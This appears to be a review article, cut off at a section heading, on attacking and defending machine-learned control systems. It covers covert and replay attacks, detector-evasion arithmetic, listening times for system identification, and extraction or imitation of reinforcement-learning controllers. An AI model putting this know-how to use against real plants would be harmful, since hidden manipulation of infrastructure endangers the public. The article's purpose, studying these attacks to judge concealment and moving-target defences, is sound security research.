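# Concealment and moving-target defences for machine-learned control systems

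## What is a learned control system, and what can an attacker do with knowledge of it?

A control system keeps a physical process near a desired condition by repeatedly measuring it and acting on it. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room, and other control systems do it for the water level in a canal, the speed of a motor or the frequency of a power grid. Engineers call any such process the plant. In a learned control system, the rule that turns measurements into actions comes from data or from trial-and-error training (reinforcement learning), whereas an engineer would once have derived it from equations. The learned rule is often a neural network.

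Many control systems run over networks, and people attack them. Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*, cite an insider who used his knowledge of a waste system in Queensland, Australia, to spill millions of litres of sewage in 2000. They also cite the Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and the hackers who caused widespread blackouts in Ukraine in 2015. These systems had conventional controllers, and most of the theory of such attacks is about conventional controllers too. Much of it also applies to learned ones, because the most dangerous attack in the theory works against any controller.

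Defenders have proposed hiding how the system works, or changing it faster than an attacker can learn it. Whether either defence is worth the effort depends on what an attacker can do with that knowledge.

### The loop and its model

At each time step k, sensors measure the plant, the controller computes a command from the readings, and actuators such as motors, valves or gates carry the command out. The plant's state, x(k), is the list of numbers that describes its condition at that moment: temperatures, speeds, water levels. The usual model is linear:

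x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k)

Here u(k) is the command and y(k) is the set of readings. The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B how commands change it, and C which parts of it the sensors measure. The noise terms w and v represent disturbances to the plant and sensor errors, respectively. Real plants are rarely linear, but a linear model is often adequate near a fixed operating point. In a linear model, the effects of two inputs add up, which will be important below.

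The controller is the rule that leads from y back to u. A conventional one can be tiny. Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a standard test case, a small electric motor whose controller amounts to one line of arithmetic:

u(k) = u(k−1) + 0.1701 e(k) − 0.1673 e(k−1)

where e is the gap between the wanted speed and the measured one. Two numbers specify the controller, and an engineer who has the motor's equation as well can prove that the loop settles down.

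A modest neural network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons has more than 16,000 weights between those layers alone. No single weight means much, and proofs about the control loop are far harder than with a simpler controller. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) treat neural controllers as untrustworthy by definition in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. Such networks make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, and small malicious changes to an input can produce a confident wrong output. They also run on large general-purpose software, which gives an intruder more ways in. Having many weights does not in itself protect a network from being copied, because a working copy only needs to give the same outputs.

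### How a detector compares readings with predictions

Most of the attacks below have to get past a detector, a program that usually runs beside the controller and has its own copy of the plant model. At each step, the detector predicts the next reading from its current estimate of the state and the command just sent, then subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. Control engineers call the difference the residue. The detector uses part of the residue to correct its estimate. While the model is good and nobody interferes, the residue contains only noise and stays near zero.

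The simplest detector raises an alarm when the residue passes a threshold. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, ran one on a laboratory rig of four connected water tanks, with a threshold that allowed 0.15 for noise plus a margin of 0.25. A common refinement, the chi-squared detector, squares the residues from a recent window of time, scales each by its normal noise, and checks whether their sum is improbably large. Either detector's threshold is a compromise, because lowering it causes more false alarms and raising it lets an attacker do more without being detected.

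Both kinds of detector receive their readings over the same channels as the controller, so an attacker who can falsify the controller's readings can also falsify the detectors'.

### Inversion and probing

An inversion attack uses observed inputs and outputs to infer something hidden. In machine learning, "model inversion" often means recovering a model's training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists such data reconstruction separately from model extraction, the theft of the model itself. A wider sense is more useful for control systems, where the hidden thing may be the training data, the controller, the plant model (A, B and C in the linear case) or the plant's present state. Engineers routinely estimate the equations of a plant or a loop from recorded signals, a task called system identification, and an attacker can use the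 same methods unchanged.

The attacker can do this by listening alone, or by sending chosen inputs or disturbances into the system and learning from the response. Fernandes and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two. Passive listening is very hard to notice but can take a long time, particularly when the plant is in a steady state and its signals carry little information. Active probing is quicker, but it makes the plant behave abnormally, which somebody may notice.

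Teixeira and colleagues sort attacks by three resources: what the attacker already knows about the system, which signals he can read, and which he can alter. In those terms, inversion and probing use access to signals to gain knowledge of the system.

### The covert attack

Smith (2011), in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*, described the attack that shows most plainly what a plant model is worth. It assumes somebody who can read, and add to, every command and every reading. The attacker adds a signal a(k) to the commands, so that the plant obeys

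x(k+1) = A x(k) + B [u(k) + a(k)] + w(k)

On a separate computer the attacker simulates what the added signal does by itself, starting from zero and leaving out the noise:

s(k+1) = A s(k) + B a(k), with s(0) = 0

The attacker then subtracts C s(k) from the readings before they reach the controller, which therefore receives

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k) − C s(k) = C [x(k) − s(k)] + v(k)

Now write z(k) for x(k) − s(k), and subtract the simulated equation from the real one. The terms in a(k) cancel:

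z(k+1) = A z(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C z(k) + v(k)

These are the equations of a plant that is not under attack, with z in place of x. Since s starts at zero, z starts where x started. The controller receives readings of z and computes commands from them, and those commands move z, just as would happen with x without the attack. The readings therefore have exactly the same probability distribution as in normal operation, as Griffioen and colleagues also point out, so no statistical test on these signals can detect the attack.

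The attacker does not need to know the noise, the plant's true state or the controller's rule. Smith notes that the result holds for nonlinear and time-varying controllers, which include neural networks. Teixeira and colleagues assign the covert attack full knowledge of the plant, controller and detector, but the algebra supports Smith, since it requires only A, B and C. Even perfect concealment of the controller therefore does not stop this attack if the plant model is left exposed.

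A plant with a single state makes it concrete. Let

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + u(k)

with a sensor that reports x directly, and let the attacker add a constant 1 to every command. The shift in the state is 1 after one step, 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9 after two, then 2.71, and in general 10 (1 − 0.9^k). It stops growing when s = 0.9 s + 1, which gives s = 10. In the long run, then, the plant sits 10 units away from where everyone thinks it is, and the attacker subtracts 10 from the sensor. On the way there the subtraction has to follow the curve. Someone who took off the full 10 at the first step, when the plant had moved by only 1, would cause a sudden drop of 9 in the readings.

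The subtraction also keeps the controller from correcting the shift. Suppose the controller's rule is u = −0.5 y. If the attacker only added 1 to the commands, feedback would hold the state to 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. If the attacker also falsifies the sensor, the state goes to 10.

All this depends on the attacker knowing the coefficient 0.9. If the attacker estimates it as 0.8, the simulated shift levels off at 5 and the attacker subtracts too little. A detector that predicts each reading from the previous one, as 0.9 y(k) + u(k), then has a residue equal to the coefficient error (0.1) times the amount subtracted at the previous step. Without noise, the figures are as follows.

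| Step | Shift caused by the added input | Subtracted with the exact model | Residue | Subtracted with 0.8 for 0.9 | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 4.10 | 0 | 3.36 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 6.51 | 0 | 4.46 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 8.78 | 0 | 4.94 | 0.49 |
| Long run | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |

Whether a lasting residue of 0.5 trips the alarm depends on the noise. If the noise is usually about 0.1, the attack will not last long, but if it is about 2, the attack may run for some time. The residue also grows in proportion to the attack, so an attacker with a rough model is limited to small or brief attacks. Smith argues that, in practice, the model's error only has to stay within what the controller was built to tolerate, though he leaves the precise bound to later work. Any measure that worsens the attacker's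 model enough to limit attacks therefore counts as a defence, even if it keeps nothing entirely secret.

Smith simulated the attack on two irrigation canals with sluice gates, a system with long delays. The attacker aimed to keep the first canal 0.1 metres below its reported level. When the operators' target was 0.64 metres, the real level fell to 0.54, and the gap remained the same when they raised the target to 0.94. The attack's largest effect on the readings was a deviation of 0.03 metres in the second canal, which appeared when the attack began and lasted ten minutes. Smith judged that ordinary noise and small changes in flow would hide it.

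These assumptions give the attacker a lot of access, and a real attacker seldom starts with all of it. *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021) studies attackers who can falsify sensors. Even an attacker with a perfect model could not strike undetected immediately, and had to complete two further stages before the worst-case attack. The attacker must also end the attack carefully. In the one-state example, an attacker who stops adding to the commands must keep falsifying the sensor for another 44 steps before the shift falls below 0.1.

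### Replay, and attacks that need less knowledge

An attacker can hide damage without a model of the plant by using a replay attack. The attacker records sensor readings during normal operation, then plays them back to the controller while attacking the plant. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this to intruders looping old footage through a security camera, and says it suits an attacker who does not know the plant's dynamics but expects it to stay in steady state.

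Stuxnet is the standard example. As *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) recounts, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them to the operators during the attack. Only an independent physical measurement, such as the sound of the machines, could have exposed it. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) found that one version cut the legitimate control program off from the plant's real signals, so that the program ran only as far as the malicious code allowed. He also cautions that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, or how much of the trouble at the plant it caused. Its makers plainly knew a great deal about centrifuges, and they needed that knowledge to break the machines, but they hid the attack by replaying a recording.

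On the water tanks, Teixeira and colleagues replayed old readings from one sensor while they emptied a tank through its tap over 80 seconds. They continued the replay until the level had recovered, and the detector never raised an alarm. Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* why prediction alone can fail to detect a replay. Under certain stability conditions, the detector's alarm rate during the replay settles back to its ordinary false-alarm rate, because the replayed readings are real ones from a healthy plant.

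A recording cannot respond to anything new, though. If the defender adds a small random signal, a "watermark", to the commands, its effect will appear in the plant's real readings but not in replayed ones. The watermark also disturbs the plant, and Chen and colleagues try to keep that disturbance small. Watermarking does not expose an exact covert attack, because the attacker subtracts only his own effect from the readings and leaves the watermark's effect where the defender expects it. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) calls covert attacks "closed-loop replay attacks". A plant model lets the attacker make the false readings react to the controller's commands, which a recording cannot do.

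An attacker with only partial knowledge can also do harm. In another of the tank experiments, the attacker slowly biased one sensor and one pump, and a tank overflowed after about two and a half minutes without an alarm. This required knowing only the system's long-run response to a constant input. Some plants also have an input pattern that drives the state away from its normal value while the pattern's effects cancel out at the sensors. The attacker must know A, B and C exactly to compute this pattern, but has to alter only the commands. This attack emptied a tank in 25 seconds, just before the alarm went off.

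### Secret designs and secret keys

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, which has lasted best, is that the system should not require secrecy and should do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system".

A design tends to leak because many people use it to build, install and repair the system, and replacing a leaked design takes years. A key is short, and the few people who hold it can change it in an afternoon.

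A plant model is a very poor secret by this standard. The size of a tank and the width of its outlet fix the numbers in A, and the owner cannot replace the tank every time the drawings leak. Anyone who records the plant's signals for long enough can also work out the numbers. A learned controller's weights are a slightly better secret because the owner can retrain the controller, though at some expense and with new testing. The closest thing to a cryptographic key is the seed proposed by Griffioen and colleagues, who make the same comparison. The seed is a secret number used to generate the order in which the system's parameters change over time, so an attacker may know every available setting and still not know which one is in use.

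The comparison with cryptography is imperfect because a plant's readings carry information about the parameters in force, as Griffioen and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a good cipher is designed so that an eavesdropper can learn almost nothing about the key from its output. The defender therefore has to change the parameters before an attacker can infer them, a problem that cryptographers mostly avoid.

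### Three kinds of protection

Concealment, or obscurity, means keeping the system's parameters, design or internal state from the attacker, for instance by guarding the files or encrypting the signals. A defender can also corrupt what an eavesdropper learns. Fernandes and colleagues add small calculated errors to the signals of a decoy plant, so that a network trained on them predicts the real motor badly. They use the method only on decoys because the same errors might disrupt a working process. Smith's attack is a useful test of any such scheme because it shows whether an outsider can still get A, B and C.

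A moving-target defence is designed on the assumption that the attacker will learn something, and is meant to make that knowledge go out of date. The defender switches the plant, the controller or some added equipment between several settings, called modes, in an order that depends on the seed. An attacker whose simulation uses the wrong mode's numbers leaves a residue, much like the attacker who mistook 0.8 for 0.9. The longer one mode stays in use, the easier it is to identify.

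A verified fallback is a simple controller that engineers have proved will keep the plant safe if it takes over while the plant is within a stated set of conditions, called the recoverable set. In the Simplex architecture, a decision module monitors the state and switches from the learned controller to the fallback before the plant leaves that set. The proof does not depend on secrecy, so the fallback is no weaker if an attacker has a perfect copy of the neural network. But the decision module needs accurate readings of the state. Suppose that in the one-state example the recoverable set runs from −8 to 8 and the controller is holding the plant at 0. Under the covert attack, the plant leaves the set at step 16, but the sensor still reports 0, so the module does not switch. The fallback therefore needs either a reading the attacker cannot falsify or a detector that catches the falsification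 in time.

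## How much can an attacker learn by watching or probing a controller?

The covert attack needs an accurate plant model, which few attackers have at the start. An attacker can learn about the system by listening, by probing, or from side information such as an engineering manual or the reward function used to train the controller. These sources reveal different things, and when the loop is in steady operation, an attacker can learn the controller much sooner than the plant.

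### What listening leaves out

Take the one-state plant again, with numbers the attacker does not know:

x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k) + w(k)

The true values are a = 0.9 and b = 1, and the controller's rule is u = −0.5x. An eavesdropper who reads both signals needs only one reading and the command that follows it to work out the −0.5. The plant is harder. Every command is −0.5 times the reading, so the recorded data obey

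x(k+1) = (a − 0.5b) x(k) + w(k)

The attacker learns only that a − 0.5b is 0.4, however long he listens. The values a = 0.65 and b = 0.5 fit his recording just as well as the true values. If he based a covert attack on them and added 1 to every command, his simulated shift would level off at about 1.4, but the added input by itself moves the plant by 10.

The attacker can resolve the ambiguity by adding 1 to a single command, which raises the next state by b above the value predicted from the recording. With noise of about 0.1, one such probe gives b to within about 0.1, and the average of 100 gives it to within 0.01. Each probe causes a residue ten times the usual noise, which a detector would probably catch. A probe of 0.1 would be hidden by the noise, but the attacker would need 10,000 of them to estimate b to within 0.01.

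An eavesdropper who can read the commands can sometimes learn b without interfering with the system, because operators change their targets and a random watermark varies the commands independently of the readings. Engineers call an input "persistently exciting" if it is rich enough to reveal all of a plant's dynamics. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that a defender could protect a plant by avoiding such inputs. Encrypting the signals or switching between controllers would also make the eavesdropper's calculations harder.

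Each observation of a neural controller reveals what it does in one state, so an attacker who watches without probing learns its behaviour only in the states the plant visits. If the controller holds a reactor near one temperature for months, the recordings contain almost nothing about what it would do in an emergency.

### Reconstructing a controller from its training objective

Side information can help an attacker copy a controller's behaviour in states he has never observed. Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, consider an attacker who wants a copy that stays within a chosen tolerance of the real controller in every state. They point out that observations alone cannot guarantee this, so they assume he also knows roughly what reward the designers used in training and roughly how the plant behaves.

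The network's weights are θ, and J(θ) is the total reward that a controller with those weights would earn on average, with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts θ to increase J and stops where no small change helps, so the slope of J is zero there. The finished controller's weights are therefore one of the points where J is flat, and an attacker can look for these points before observing the controller.

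In this offline phase, the attacker lays a grid over all possible weight settings. At each grid point he estimates J, changes each weight by a small amount c, estimates J again, and computes the slope from the difference. He fits a smooth function to these slopes. A constraint solver then searches for weight settings where the fitted slope is close enough to zero, and each new solution must lie at least a set distance from the earlier ones. When the solver finds no more solutions, the attacker has a list of candidate controllers. Sajid and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, at least one candidate meets the tolerance everywhere.

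The threshold for "close enough to zero" has to allow for error in the attacker's version of J. If that version can be wrong by m, the slope can be wrong by 2m/c from this alone. With c = 0.05, as in the experiments, an error of 0.01 in J can put the slope off by up to 0.4. A larger nudge reduces this error but averages the slope over a wider range. An attacker with only a vague idea of the reward has to accept many more candidates, so keeping the reward function private has some value.

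In the online phase, the attacker watches the real controller, computes what each candidate would have done in the same state, and discards any candidate whose action differs from the real one by more than the tolerance.

Sajid and colleagues tested the attack on two standard simulated tasks. In the first, a controller with 11 parameters balanced a pendulum. The offline phase produced 2,047 candidates, of which five were within the guaranteed distance of the true weights. The attacker then observed 150 state-action pairs in each of 25 runs from different starting points. Between 1 and 13 candidates remained after each run, with an average of 4.24. In a run that left two candidates, the better one differed from the real controller by at most 0.037 across a random sample of states, within the tolerance of 0.04.

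The second task was to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, using a network of three layers with 13 neurons each. After 150 observations, between 2 and 23 of the 9,136 candidates remained, with an average of 6.13. The tolerance of 0.55 is loose, since commands in the standard continuous version of this task run only from −1 to 1. One surviving candidate matched the controller along the observed path but exceeded the tolerance elsewhere. An attacker who only listened could not have told it from a good copy, but one able to push the car into a state where the survivors disagreed could have eliminated it with one observation.

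The grid limits the method to very small networks. With only two trial values per weight, 11 weights give 2,048 grid points, and every further weight doubles the number. For a network with 16,000 weights, the count has more than 4,800 digits. The procedure would also list many equivalent networks as separate candidates, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the controller's behaviour. Thirteen neurons can be arranged in more than six billion ways.

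The car's network has more than 200 weights, too many to cover with a full grid. The paper does not report its grid spacing, but 9,136 candidates are far too few for a complete list. The attack worked on the car, but the proof probably does not cover that experiment. The pendulum result is better supported, but that controller has only 11 parameters, and few real controllers are that small.

### Copying by imitation

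An attacker who only wants a working copy of a controller does not need its weights. He can train his own network to imitate the controller, and the difficulty depends mainly on how complicated the controller's behaviour is. Imitation learning, a family of methods for teaching machines from human demonstrations, can do this with the controller as the demonstrator. Attackers had already copied image classifiers by sending them queries, and around 2020 researchers extended the idea to controllers.

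Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, used the cart-pole task, in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Their attacker passively recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps, including the rewards, and had a replica of the environment to practise in. The attacker copied controllers trained with three common algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO2), looked for small changes to the sensor readings that would make the copy choose a different action, and then tried the same changes on the original. The table gives the average number of successes in an episode of 500 steps.

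| Steps observed | DQN | A2C | PPO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |

So the number of observations matters a great deal for this attack, though less for some controllers than for others. It mattered much less in a second experiment, where the attacker used the copy only to decide when to interfere and which action to force. Behzadan and Hsu assumed that he could force the action whenever he tried. Between 6 and 11 well-timed interventions per episode then removed nearly all of the controller's reward, even when the copy came from 1,000 observations. It seems that a rough copy is good enough for choosing when to interfere, but that the attacker needs a better one to manipulate the inputs precisely.

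Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, studied an attacker with less information, who did not know the network's structure or its training algorithm but could run the controller in its normal environment and see the states and actions. The attack starts by guessing the algorithm. Chen and colleagues trained 50 controllers with each of five algorithms, recorded their sequences of actions, and trained a classifier to identify the algorithm from those sequences. On cart-pole it was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing, and the rate ranged from 54% to 99% depending on the algorithm. When they added a layer to the target networks, the average fell only to 71.6%.

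The attacker then trains two networks against each other. One learns to imitate the controller, and the other learns to distinguish the imitation's behaviour from the original's. On cart-pole, the copies earned the same reward as the originals. For a controller trained with PPO, the copy's action probabilities nearly matched the original's in 97% of states. A new controller trained with the same algorithm on the same task behaved quite differently, so the copy had learned this particular controller's behaviour as well as how to solve the task.

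When the attacker guessed the wrong algorithm, the copies rarely earned high rewards. But the algorithm was hard to hide in these tests, because an attacker could usually identify it from the controller's actions.

Both studies measured imitation on cart-pole, which has four state variables and two possible actions. Neither measured how many more observations imitation requires when the plant has hundreds of sensors and the controller behaves differently in rare conditions.

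Attempts to copy a model can also fail. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory by Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022), describes attacks on the kinds of machine-learning model that might support a remotely operated nuclear reactor. In one group of tests, the attackers used automated model-building tools to copy other models, including a recurrent network that predicted the next points of a wave. In a typical case the copy's prediction showed "a glaring discrepancy" from the original's, and on another wave the gap was only slightly smaller. One of the tools also needed an inconvenient amount of memory. Because these models made predictions and did not control a plant, the tests are weak evidence of how hard a controller is to copy. They do show that an attacker who runs a standard tool on recorded outputs may get a useless copy, so he would need to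 check it against fresh observations before relying on it.

### Using what was learned

Many machines contain several learned models and rules for when to use each. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, ask how an attacker would plan against such a machine. They treat it as a set of operating states. A self-driving car, for example, might be stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, decelerating, passing or parking. Their attacker knows all the states and the possible moves between them, but he knows little about the models beyond how likely he is to succeed in forcing a given action in a given state. He also has an estimate of what the machine does in each state when left alone, which he could get by passive observation.

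From this, the attacker can compute the best action to try to force in every state. Each attempt succeeds with probability α, in which case the car takes the forced action. Otherwise the car does what it would normally have done, and the attacker tries again from the state it ends up in. Standard planning methods find an exact solution when the numbers are known.

Suppose the attacker wants to stop a car that is keeping its lane. He can try to push it towards decelerating or towards parking. The better choice depends on how easily he can force a stop from each of those states, and therefore on the sensors used there, even if the lane-keeping models don't use those sensors. How the car usually responds to hazards also matters. A fake obstacle will stop a car that tends to brake, but a car that tends to pass will drive round it, so the attacker would have to fake a blockage across several lanes.

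An attacker who had copied only the lane-keeping model would not know any of this, so hiding the overall structure might make an attack harder to plan even after individual models have leaked. However, Choi and colleagues' work is at an early stage and uses an illustrative car. They also assume that the structure is known, so they do not measure how much hiding it would help.

### How long must the attacker listen?

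Imperfect knowledge limits an attacker only if the defender can detect the errors it causes. Khojasteh and colleagues worked out how long an attacker must listen before his errors become too small to notice. Their plant is

x(k+1) = a x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

and the defender knows a exactly. The attacker can read the states and commands, and he knows how strong the noise is and that commands enter with a coefficient of 1. Only a is missing. He listens for L steps, forms an estimate â, and then takes over. From that point he sends the plant whatever commands he likes, while the controller receives readings from a simulation that uses â.

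The defender predicts each reading as a x + u and checks whether the average square of the residue is within δ of the usual noise variance. During the attack, the residue also contains (â − a) times the previous fake reading. If P is the average square of the fake readings, the defender's long-run average rises by P(â − a)². The attacker therefore goes undetected in the long run exactly when

|â − a| < √(δ/P)

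If he estimates a by least squares, the ordinary method of fitting a line, his chance of getting this close is at least

1 − 2 / (1 + δ/P)^(L/2)

whatever rule the controller uses. In one of the paper's examples, δ/P is 0.11. The formula then guarantees him nothing for the first 13 steps. After 20 steps his chance of success is at least 30%, after 40 it is at least 75%, and after 100 it is at least 99%. For a loop that runs ten times a second, 100 steps take ten seconds.

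Khojasteh and colleagues also limit what any attacker can achieve, however clever his method. Suppose that all he knows at first is that a lies somewhere between −R and R, with every value equally likely. Then his chance of deceiving the detector is at most

(I + 1) / log₂(R / √(δ/P))

where I is the amount of information, in bits, that the recorded signals carry about a. The denominator is roughly the number of bits he needs to pin a down closely enough. This limit is weak in practice. With R = 0.9 and the same δ/P, it cannot fall below 69%, even for an attacker who has recorded nothing. Such an attacker could simply guess a = 0 and be close enough 37% of the time, because the detector tolerates such a large error.

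In simulations, an attacker who had listened for only 8 steps deceived the detector more often than one who replayed a 20-step recording. The first attack also outperformed replay on a plant with two states and on a nonlinear plant, where the attacker did not know the form of the equation and so fitted a flexible statistical model.

The defender can try to slow the attacker down by adding a protective signal to the commands, which disrupts the attacker's learning before the attack begins. A watermark would not help against this attacker, whose fake readings respond to the commands, as in a covert attack.

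In one test, Khojasteh and colleagues added random noise with a variance of 9 or 16 to the commands of a plant whose own noise had a variance of 1. The attacker then succeeded less often for the same listening time, and they explain this by saying that the noise worsened his estimate. Their formula for the least-squares error points the other way:

â − a = Σ w(k) x(k) / Σ x(k)²

Random commands make the state swing more widely, which increases the fraction's denominator faster than its numerator. An attacker who reads the full command, as the paper assumes, should get a better estimate. The wider swings also make the detector more sensitive to any remaining error, and the two effects roughly cancel. The simulated benefit is therefore hard to explain and is weak evidence for adding plain noise. The paper warns that strong noise may speed up an attacker's learning.

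Their other protective signal has a clearer rationale. The limit on the attacker's information depends on the size of a x + u, the predictable part of the next state. The signal steers the state closer to zero at every step, which shrinks this part, so the recordings contain less information about a. They tried shrinking it by a fifth and by a half. The attacker succeeded less often, but control performance, measured by the squares of the states and commands, got worse.

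All this assumes that the attacker finishes listening before he starts manipulating the system. Khojasteh and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could start with small manipulations and enlarge them as his estimate improves.

### When the defender is learning too

A defender who relies on reinforcement learning may have no plant model to compare readings with. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, show how he can use the controller's own expectations. Many such controllers learn a function Q(x, u), the total future reward to expect after taking action u in state x and acting well from then on. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, with γ between 0 and 1. If V(x) is the best Q available in state x, and x′ is the state that follows, the correct Q satisfies the Bellman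 equation:

Q(x, u) = average of [r + γ V(x′)]

where r is the immediate reward. The controller expects a certain total, and on average the reward it gets plus the discounted value of where it lands should match. The test computes Q(x, u) − r − γ V(x′) at every step and averages the results separately for each combination of state and action. It raises an alarm if any of these averages is too far from zero, after leaving out combinations that have come up too rarely.

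"Too far" depends on how well the controller has learned. If its Q values are wrong by at most ε, then Q(x, u) contributes an error of up to ε and γV(x′) up to γε. Without an attack, every average therefore settles within (1 + γ)ε of zero, and the alarm threshold goes there. An attacker who invents the next states from an imperfect model shifts the average of r + γV(x′) by some amount, which Rani and Franceschetti call the value drift. The controller's own errors can hide up to (1 + γ)ε of it. Detection without false alarms is therefore certain, given enough time, if the smallest drift over all states and actions satisfies

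Φ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε

With γ = 0.4 and Q values accurate to within 0.1, the threshold is 0.14 and the drift has to exceed 0.28. The paper calls this condition both necessary and sufficient, but the alarm responds to the largest average, so one badly modelled action that occurs often enough can expose an attacker who models the others accurately.

The test can only detect errors in the attacker's model that change the expected reward. Rani and Franceschetti tested it on a simulated random walk along 11 positions, with the highest reward in the middle and equal rewards at equal distances on either side. An attacker whose model swapped left and right at the middle position would cause no drift there, though a detector with a plant model would catch the error at once. If the attacker's model is exact, the drift is zero everywhere, as the algebra of the covert attack suggests.

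Under this condition, detection is a race between the defender's learning and the attacker's. The attacker's best method is to count how often each state follows each action, and after t_b observations his error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t_b. The defender's error in Q shrinks in proportion to 1/√t_a, where t_a is his learning time. To keep his error a fixed fraction of the attacker's, the defender needs t_a to grow in proportion to t_b. Rani and Franceschetti prove that this is the best possible rate and that their test achieves it. In their simulations, with 1,000 trials for each pair of learning times, a straight line separated the cases where the defender usually won from those where he usually lost.

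The slope of that line depends on γ, the weight the controller gives to the future. The required learning time is proportional to (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 for the γ of 0.4 in the simulations and about 3,600 for a γ of 0.9. By this formula, the controller with the higher γ needs a head start about 400 times as long. Values close to 1 are common in practice, and Behzadan and Hsu's attacker used 0.99.

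An attacker can also interfere during only a fraction ν of the steps. The condition then becomes νΦ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε, so an attacker who is active a tenth of the time can tolerate errors ten times as large. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, because the test needs many visits to the same state and action before its averages settle. Some of the attacks on Teixeira and colleagues' water tanks lasted less than half a minute.

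The defender's relative advantage shrinks over time, because an eavesdropper can learn about the plant from every step that teaches the defender. Suppose the defender has been learning for a year when the attacker starts to listen, and both continue. After three months, the defender has five times as much experience as the attacker, the ratio in Rani and Franceschetti's first demonstration. After a year the defender has twice as much, and after nine years only 11% more. Changing the plant's parameters would force the attacker to start again, but it would do the same to a defender who knows the plant only through what the controller has learned.

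## Does hiding a controller's parameters and logic protect it?

Most of the attackers described so far never opened the controller, but companies that protect machine-learning models worry more about a thief who obtains the device and copies the weights. A defender therefore has to hide both the stored model and its behaviour. The behaviour is much harder to hide because the controller has to act on the plant at every step, and anyone who can read the sensors and commands can record its decisions.

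Defenders mostly use six measures, which differ in what they hide and from whom.

| Measure | What it hides | From whom | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld documentation | The design and the training objective | Outsiders without a device | Leaks by staff and suppliers, the file on the device, behaviour |
| Obfuscated or compiled model file | The network's layout | Someone who copies the file | Automated reconstruction, or running the file as it is |
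| Weights scrambled with a secret key | The values of the weights | Someone who copies the file or reads the graphics chip's memory | Patterns that survive the scrambling, theft of the key |
| Trusted hardware | Weights and keys while in use | Other software on the device | Physical tampering, timing, behaviour |
| Query limits | Answers beyond a quota | Users of a remote service | Watching the control loop |
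| Rounded or perturbed outputs | The exact commands | Anyone who reads them | Averaging over many observations |

Withholding documentation takes almost no effort and makes an attack harder, particularly if the attacker needs the reward function. It helps much less once he has the device. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, an overview of AI on phones, that models come in recognisable file formats and use standard software interfaces, so a thief knows what to look for.

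### Files that attackers can open

The best measurements come from phone apps, because researchers can download hundreds of thousands of them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. In the largest study it covers, researchers searched more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Unpacking the app was enough for 49% of all models and 34% of distinct ones. Methods that read the device's memory, or inferred the model from side effects such as timing, often failed on real apps even when they had worked in the laboratory.

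Developers can make the model file harder to read by disguising the network's structure or by compiling the network into machine code that contains no readable description of its layers. Automated tools can reverse much of this. One tool recovered 18 common networks from compiled code with 99% accuracy, and another converted 92.6% of 244 models from real apps into a form an attacker can study.

In the study of 244 models, attackers with a readable copy of a model found small input changes that fooled it in 89% of attempts, compared with 10% for an ordinary attack that used only the model's outputs. Successfully hiding the file can therefore make a large difference, but the 10% figure depends on the attack method. In another study, attackers trained a substitute model on recorded inputs and outputs, and fooled ten real apps 67% of the time on average.

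An attacker may not need to read the model file. DeMistify, a tool that generates scripts to run an app's model under the attacker's control, worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Unlike an eavesdropper, an attacker with a running copy of a controller could feed it any state, including emergencies that the real plant has never had.

Phone apps are an imperfect guide to controllers. Many of them use adapted versions of public networks, which are easier to recognise than a controller that an engineer trained for one plant. Of the 44 defence papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues found, 27 aim to protect intellectual property and none deals with inputs designed to fool the model, but a plant operator cares less about theft than about how a thief might use the model. An attacker may not need to steal the model at all, since one attack that tampered with the step that prepares images for the model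 succeeded on 82% of 320 apps without any knowledge of the model.

### Trusted hardware and scrambled weights

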